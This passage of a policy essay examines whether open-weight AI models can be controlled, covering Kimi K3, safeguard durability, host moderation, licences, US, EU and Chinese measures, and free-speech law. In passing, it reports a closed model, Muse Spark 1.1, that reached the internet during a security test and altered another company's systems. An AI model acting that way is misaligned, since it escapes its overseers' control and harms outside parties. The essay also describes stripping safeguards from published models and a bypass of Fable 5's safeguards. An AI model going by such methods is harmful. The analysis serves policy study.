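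The community that formed around LLaMA is evidence that the removals achieved little. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. More than 61,000 people commented there between March 2023 and January 2025. By the end of that period, they were mostly discussing newer models that developers had published deliberately. Meta had released Llama 2 to the public in July 2023, which left it little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the original model.

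Vetting recipients is weak protection for a file because one leak is enough to spread it. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 1,000 people, each with a one in a thousand chance of leaking them. If their decisions are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will leak them. Careful vetting lowers each person's chance of leaking, but the developer would also have to keep the group small.

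### How much hardware does K3 need?

LLaMA spread quickly partly because people could run it at home. K3 is about 43 times as large as the biggest LLaMA model. The table shows how much memory the weights alone would need at three levels of compression, calculated by multiplying the number of parameters by the memory each one takes.

| Bits per parameter | Smallest LLaMA (7 billion) | Largest LLaMA (65 billion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
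|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 14 GB | 130 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 7 GB | 65 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 33 GB | 1,400 GB |

A top gaming graphics card has about 32 GB of memory, so K3 would fill 44 of them even at 4 bits. Downloading the file is much easier than running it. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, could download the 4-bit version in a little over three hours.

K3's design reduces the computation it needs but not the memory. The model contains 896 "experts", blocks of parameters that specialise during training, and it uses 16 of them for each small piece of text. Only about 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, are active at once. But any expert may be needed next, so a fast system has to keep all of them in memory, and engineers spread them across many processors. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a technical paper on running the model faster, considers arrangements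 with 8, 16 and 32 processors.

According to the headline of 张's article, running K3 costs at least 2 million, presumably in yuan, or roughly $280,000. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, and renting machines for a few days would cost far less. The hardware requirement therefore keeps most hobbyists from running K3 themselves, but it doesn't stop everyone who might do serious harm.

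A control on large data centres would not stop someone from running a smaller model at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has public weights under a permissive licence. Its 27 billion parameters would take up about 14 GB at 4 bits each and fit on one gaming card.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models matters because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, where the developer can watch for misuse. Defenders can prepare before an open model catches up, for instance by fixing the software flaws that an attacker could use the model to find.

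How K3 compared with other models depended on the task. Moonshot conceded at launch that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it second only to Fable 5 at office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations (*Kimi K3*, 2026). But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model.

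K3 was much weaker at hacking. It scored 32.2% overall in the tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A model can therefore come close to the best closed models in ordinary work and still be far behind in a dangerous skill.

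Moonshot released the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was about as good as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, at attacking three simulated computer networks. According to the institute, it was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network in the test.

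*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

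Estimates of how far open-weight models lag are longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a comparison that the research group Epoch AI made before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

| Estimate | Ability | Best open models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
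| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. The cybersecurity gap has also narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. The institute's latest tests suggest the gap has stayed about the same since July.

Standard tests may make open models look better than they are. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Governments that can test those models may therefore get more warning than the public figures suggest.

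### Can safeguards survive publication?

A company that keeps a model's weights private can quickly change the safeguards for every customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can only release a safer version. The old copies keep working, and people who want the dangerous version have the least reason to update.

Besides removing safeguards on purpose, people sometimes weaken them by accident when adapting a model for a harmless use, and standard tests often miss the change, according to Özcan and colleagues. The safeguards may still deter people who use the model as published, including customers of a platform that leaves them in place.

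Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two leading methods. Both had seemed durable in their inventors' tests but failed after small changes to those tests. A developer can't know in advance what every attacker will try, so a safeguard that survives a few chosen attacks may still be weak.

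A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge using up to 300 million tokens (small pieces of text) on the subject. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, and did no worse at unrelated tasks.

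But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Each model had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of K3's size, so the results may not hold for the largest models. Because developers must filter the data before training, the method does nothing about models already in circulation. Filtering would also probably work less well against hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

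Developers can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. This is a sensible way to test how much risk a release adds, but the result depends on how well the developer imitates an attacker, and attackers' methods may improve after the release.

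### What have hosts removed?

Hosts began moderating models before they had clear rules for it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how, in 2022, the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. He had the model post more than 30,000 messages there, then uploaded it to Hugging Face as "GPT-4chan".

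Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first offered to keep the model available for download, with stronger warnings and no way to try it on the website. Staff eventually blocked access completely, though copies remained available elsewhere.

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos, because they are tools as well as content. The same model might help one person study hate speech and another produce it. A host usually cannot tell from the file how a model will be used.

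GitHub had faced the same difficulty with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed a researcher's working demonstration of an attack on email software made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Security researchers objected that defenders learn from such demonstrations. GitHub then changed its policy to allow tools with both defensive and criminal uses, but to forbid using its service to support an attack in progress. It has since banned projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

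Some users of Civitai, a host for image-generating models, published models that imitated real people, and others used them to make pornography. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and the demands of payment companies. The payment companies had influence over Civitai, as they did over the spam sellers, because it needed money from customers. But in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

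Hugging Face now has a content policy and lets publishers "gate" a model, so that people must identify themselves or get approval before they download it. Gating gives the publisher a list of recipients, but LLaMA leaked even though its early recipients had also needed approval. Gating is more useful for warning people or keeping out casual users than for containing a model that one recipient wants to leak.

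### Do licence terms bind anyone?

A developer can publish weights and still forbid some uses in the licence. These restrictions can work only if the licence reaches the people who use the model and the developer can enforce it.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tested whether publishers on Hugging Face include the documents that common licences require. The three permissive licences they studied allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both documents. Among 16,408 applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

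Large organisations did no better. Only 7 of the 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers had both documents. Even when a model had both, 5.75% of the applications using it kept its copyright notice. The sample covers fairly popular models whose publishers had named their training data. Publishers do that for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, so the rest could be better or worse.

These licences contain no safety rules, and a missing document mostly creates a legal risk for the next user. The audit therefore shows careless paperwork, not dangerous use. But if publishers and programmers neglect conditions that take almost no effort to meet, they will probably neglect more demanding ones too.

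A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), confirms this. It traced licences written specially for AI models, many of which forbid uses such as surveillance. Applications built with these models carried the same type of licence only 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with this type of licence, 314 had dropped it. Dropping the licence does not cancel the original terms, and most of these applications may never have broken them, but the next user would have no way of knowing that the terms existed.

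Enforcement is even harder when the user is a foreign government. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Meta would have had little chance of enforcing the licence against the Chinese military in court.

Licence terms seem to influence large companies. The licence for Moonshot's K3 lets people use, change and sell the model. But Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that a company selling access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot has talked to Microsoft and DigitalOcean about taking up to 30% of the revenue.

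The compliance model predicts that companies like these would rather negotiate than ignore the terms. Moonshot also has a reason to enforce the clause, since it would receive the money. But few developers would profit from suing a small user who broke a safety rule.

### Who would lose by acting?

Every party along the path could do something to slow a dangerous model, but acting would cost each of them something.

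| Stage | Who could act | What they could do | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer | Keep the weights private | Users, attention and outside improvements |
| Upload | Host | Refuse, gate or delete the file | Visitors and goodwill |
| Copying | People sharing the file | Stop sharing | Very little money, but perhaps a cause they believe in |
| Rented hardware | Cloud firms and model platforms | Refuse the model or check customers | Revenue |
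| Owned hardware | The user | Stop using the model | Privacy and control |

Developers publish weights partly for commercial reasons. According to Huxiu, Chinese companies have used openness to compete, while earning money from paid access and business services. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, continues to publish some models under a permissive licence. It raised its access prices by 83% in early 2026, and use still grew by 400%. Publishing weights does not stop customers from paying for convenience, and a developer that withheld them might lose those customers to a more open rival.

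A host risks little by removing an obscure or offensive model but much more by refusing a famous one. K3 received more than 4,000 likes within half an hour, which Delangue called the fastest start of any release on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had refused it, another host would have taken it and gained those visitors.

Cloud firms and model platforms have the strongest financial reason to keep open models available. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one platform, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Chip makers benefit too, because every company running its own copy needs processors. In July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a public letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early, and within four days the number of signatories had grown to 133. But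 these businesses are also good control points because they are so large.

Lee and colleagues found that hobbyists on the forum r/LocalLLaMA valued other things, including privacy, the freedom to experiment and a model that no company could change or withdraw. Some also wanted to avoid the restrictions that companies build into their models. The study covers a single forum, but for people like these, losing control of the model would matter in itself. For them, the main drawbacks of open models were difficult software and weaker performance than closed models.

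One country can achieve only so much by restraining its own developers, because foreign laboratories can still publish weights. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, while K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best open model in the world would therefore be just as good if American companies stopped publishing weights. If only the Chinese companies stopped, the gap between open and closed models would widen by about three months.

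## What have governments done about open-weight models?

No major government appears to have imposed a general ban on publishing model weights. US officials have twice left open-weight models out of measures they designed for closed ones, and their most forceful action, in June 2026, was against a company that had kept its weights private. The European Union places fewer requirements on open-source developers unless their model is large enough to count as a systemic risk. China encourages publication, though it has reportedly considered limiting it.

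| Measure | Who has to comply | Where it acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on weights, January 2025 | Owners of the largest closed models | Transfers abroad | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| US order on two Claude models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Customers' access | Ended after 18 days |
| US pre-release review, August 2026 | Developers of leading closed models, voluntarily | Before release | Unpublished in mid-October |
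| US bills on Chinese models | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Government purchasing | Not law in mid-October |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Chip sellers | Data centres abroad | Issued |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model developers | Release in the EU | In force |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Businesses that supply or use them | The finished product | In force since 2 December 2026 |
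| British law on child abuse image generators | Anyone | Making, possession and supply | Passed, not yet in force |

### NTIA's advice to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping people make biological weapons or attack computer systems. NTIA received 332 public comments and published the study in 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

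The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the benefits of openness important. Published weights reduce a few large companies' hold on the market, protect users' privacy and let people with little money do AI research. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and keep the ability to restrict access later. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models took to match closed ones.

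The report's advice to wait was not binding. It was reasonable for 2024, but waiting is a sound policy only if someone has decided what would end the wait. American testers have since measured the abilities of leading open models, including Kimi K3, before and after release, but the US government does not appear to have published a level of ability at which it would act.

### The 2025 export rule

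In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that mainly covered AI chips but also required a licence to send the weights of some closed models to much of the world. The licence requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any had then reached.

The rule did not cover published weights. It also did not cover any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model's weights is pointless if people can download a better model. The Commerce Department could in principle have controlled published weights too, as it had done with files for printing guns.

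A company might need a licence to store its weights in a data centre abroad, but not to post the same file on the internet for everyone. This gave companies an incentive to publish their weights, but the effect would probably have been small, because few would give away their most valuable product to avoid paperwork.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. More than a year later, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

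### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including its foreign employees in the United States. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

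Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so it shut off both models for everybody. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and had found that other public models could detect them without a bypass.

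That argument about marginal risk comes from a company with a lot of revenue at stake. But four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the same point six days later. In a letter to Lutnick, they asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

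The order was also legally unusual. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

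Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, after finding that Anthropic had adequate safeguards (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

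The order took effect within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and ran the service. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would have come too late if the file was already public. The United States therefore has its strongest powers over models whose makers can already monitor for misuse. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right control points.

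### A voluntary review for closed models

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the executive order disclaimed any power to require licences or approval.

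White House officials presented the scheme for testing AI models to more than ten companies on 4 August. Two people at the meeting said advisers had told the companies that open-weight models would not be tested for now (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The scheme covers a closed model if it is good enough at attacking and defending computer systems, but the threshold is secret. An open-weight model could still face a review later if its abilities improved sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

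The White House had still not published the scheme on 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear, among other things, which models the scheme covers. Most of what is known about the exemption therefore comes from people who attended the meeting or spoke to reporters.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House decided its model was a security risk. Developers had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. In late June OpenAI had also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

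Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, thinks the exemption makes no sense. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as its main example. This closed model got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests.

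Testers can measure what an open model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. This addresses the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is a waste of time because anyone can remove them. Testing before release is also more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withhold the weights after publishing them.

A better defence of the exemption is that a review would slow American open models while Chinese developers kept publishing. But a 30-day wait is short when American open models already trail closed ones by months. The harm would be greater if a secret threshold and the threat of an export order made companies reluctant to publish at all.

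### Chinese models in the American market

In the summer of 2026, US officials considered a more direct restriction. *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Axios reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, after Kimi K3 revived earlier proposals. Some officials wanted to use export controls to punish distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

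Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies responded four days later with their public letter, which warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted in Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. However, Meta had begun selling access to the closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks before the letter, and might consider it a frontier model. OpenAI, which does sell access to closed frontier models, signed later.

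MacCarthy believes this campaign helped win the exemption from the August review, although its original target was a ban. The timing fits, but the White House has not explained its reasons.

As of 15 October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). That may have changed by 21 October, when Beijing Review published an objection from China's commerce ministry to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

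Adding a company to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its models. The list restricts exports to the company, such as chips, and has no effect on files the company gives away. Zhipu was already on the list in September when it published a model that NIST, the US standards agency, called the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

Congress has concentrated on government purchasing. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models derived from those companies' models by further training, compression, merging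 or distillation. Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote.

These bills use the government's purchasing power. A supplier that wants a federal contract has a strong reason to comply, and might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. But it is hard to find out what the software contains, because programmers who build on a model often lose its licence and may also lose the record of its origin.

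For a November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, investigators spent seven months examining how American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, chose their models. They found that companies already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees compare the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. A model can be harder to find than a radio on a mast, because somebody may have renamed it and built it into another product.

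The committees recommend building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies. The main headings of their recommendations do not include a ban on downloading Chinese weights.

A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November restricts sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the change in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but would not affect those already published.

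### What the EU asks of open-source models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that release general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, a developer has had to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

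Open-source developers do not have to provide the two kinds of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption makes sense because anyone can examine a published model, although the weights do not show what data went into it.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement from companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence would therefore not qualify, and Kimi K3's probably wouldn't either.

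The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule, poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

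Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K2, a much smaller predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold.

The EU has applied its main safety duties to the most powerful models whether or not their weights are public, a step the White House declined to take. Some of those duties are poorly suited to open models, because a developer cannot report incidents it never sees or protect weights it has already published.

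The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall could at most remove the official copy and perhaps lead large businesses to stop using the model. A fine is also a weak threat to a foreign developer with no customers or assets in Europe.

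### Bans on harmful products

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July.

This rule covers what a product does, so publishing the product under an open-source licence is no defence. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules on finished systems, but not from its bans. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the apps advertise, take payments and depend on app stores, which gives regulators ways to restrict them.

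The AI Act's ban does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making such images at home is a matter for national criminal law. The Act also distinguishes a model from a finished system, such as an app built around the model. It is less clear how the ban would apply to someone who uploads only a file of weights, because they might argue that the file is not a system.

The British law on child abuse image generators avoids both problems because it also applies to individuals who possess one. Someone who further trains a harmless published model to produce such images will commit an offence even if they never share the resulting model. A copy found on a seized computer can support a charge without proof of who published it.

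Both laws are easier to justify than a general restriction on weights, because the products they cover have hardly any lawful use. Restricting a capable coding model that can also attack computers would be much harder to justify, since it has many lawful uses.

### China's support for publication

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to pass a security assessment and register their models, and they are responsible for illegal content. The rules do not cover developers that offer no such service, so publishing model weights for people abroad does not by itself trigger them.

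China's government favours publishing model weights. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the US House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who hope that cheap exports will create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. This interpretation comes from a committee that wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, and Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish.

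This support may not be permanent. The committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. China would have a legal basis for this, because it already requires licences to export certain technologies. In 2020 it added some kinds of AI to the list, including the personalised recommendations used by apps such as TikTok. But any new limits did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable Chinese open model, on 4 November.

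If the Chinese government stopped companies from publishing their models' weights, it would affect the supply of new open models more than anything the US government has done so far, because Chinese companies make the best ones. Such a ban could also be easier to enforce, since only a handful of companies train those models and they depend on the state's goodwill.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

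A US law against publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In earlier cases, judges accepted encryption source code as speech (*Bernstein* and *Junger*) but upheld an order against a DVD decryption program (*Corley*). No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

People who think model weights are speech can cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling records of which drugs doctors prescribe. The Court said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. Weights are information too, and some researchers study them to learn how a model works. Publishing them lets other scientists check a developer's claims, much as publishing source code did for cryptographers.

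People also use models to write and to look things up. In 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper because it burdened newspapers, even though ink and paper are not themselves speech. A ban on weights might similarly burden the speech that people produce with them. A further precedent for Chinese models is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court ruled that the post office could not require Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before delivering it.

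The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Unlike source code, weights come from training, and nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. A few researchers study weights, but most people download them to run the model. Kerr's point about the padlock also applies to weights.

The government could also win without settling that question, by relying on the test that judges used in *Corley* for rules on what a program does. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. The law enforced this by barring app stores and hosting companies from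 distributing TikTok, and Congress could write a similar one for hosts of AI models.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about most uses of weights, but a blanket ban could still fail. Judges would ask why the government needed to stop publication of every large model to prevent a few kinds of misuse, and whether people could already get the same help elsewhere. A rule aimed at models with a tested ability to build cyberattacks would be easier to defend, while one requiring every developer to get permission before publishing would look more like the licensing system in *Bernstein*.

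The reason Congress gave for a restriction would also matter in court. The House committees object to Chinese models partly because of the models' hacking ability, and partly because a model's answers reflect its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices." A law based on hacking would restrict a dangerous function, but one meant to protect Americans from those priorities and assumptions would target ideas, and courts almost always strike down such laws.

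## Which lessons carry over to model weights, and which do not?

No earlier case is a complete guide to model weights, because weights share different features with different goods. People can copy weights as easily as gun files, but only a few organisations can produce the best models, and the largest models need scarce equipment to run. The table compares five goods on the properties that largely decide whether a distribution control can work.

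| | Making another copy | Suppliers | Scarce input | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun kits | Takes materials and a factory | A few firms, one of them dominant | The almost finished frame | No serial numbers before the new rules |
| Gun files | Costs almost nothing | Hundreds of designers, many anonymous | None that is hard to buy | Copies leave no common record |
| Encryption software | Costs almost nothing | A few large firms for mass-market products, but any programmer can publish | None | Copies leave no common record |
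| Precursors | Takes a chemical plant | Few for some chemicals, many for others | The chemical, until producers find a substitute | Sellers can record sales, but the finished drug has no marking |
| Model weights | Costs almost nothing | A handful of leading developers, several of them in China | AI chips, for the largest models | Copies leave no common record, but cloud firms know their customers |

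Before a developer publishes its weights, a government can deal with one identifiable company, as it could with a kit maker. After publication, the weights spread like gun files, although running the largest models still takes hardware, much as producing a drug takes a particular chemical. A rule that works before publication may therefore be useless afterwards.

### Nuclear weapons, the internet, encryption and genetics

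Vermeer, writing for the American research organisation RAND, compared AI with four other technologies. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to control AI. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but only ten have, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Governments also tried to keep the knowledge secret, but could not undo a leak. They had more success controlling things that inspectors can detect, such as nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles.

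A small profession can agree to restrain itself, as biologists did with genetic engineering in the 1970s. They stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. Such restraint is harder to maintain in a larger field with more money at stake. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of genetically edited babies, in breach of national rules. Other researchers had known about the experiment and had not stopped it.

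The internet grew well under light private governance, but its founders saw no serious threat to human safety. Vermeer cites encryption as a warning and concludes that policymakers should be wary of any approach that "substantially depends on controlling the distribution of nonphysical assets", such as model weights.

Vermeer's advice for AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like nuclear inspections might work. If the risks are small, governments can leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap, the problem is harder, and Vermeer thinks shared professional norms would be a better model than strict controls on files.

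By late 2026 AI fitted more than one of these descriptions, because a model like Kimi K3 needs a small data centre while a 27-billion-parameter model runs on a gaming graphics card. Vermeer chose the four technologies because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so they are not a fair sample for calculating a success rate. But the four cases, like the evidence on precursors and gun files, suggest that governments control physical things better than information.

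### "Once published, it cannot be controlled"

This is true of the copies people already have. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish, and Meta's attempt to remove the leaked LLaMA weights is consistent with this.

A government can still influence how easy a published model is to find, run and build into a product. The encryption rules kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, even though they did not remove PGP from circulation. Hosts and cloud firms have a similar influence over models, since most people would rather use a website than set up their own server.

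Hosts have used this influence sparingly. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the company had been hosting more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, and many remained. That number is a poor measure of the danger, since an uncensored model can also be incompetent, but it does show that people looking for such models have little need to search underground sites.

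Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face's collection of models large. But it also has far more to lose than a volunteer host if a government makes hosts liable for dangerous files.

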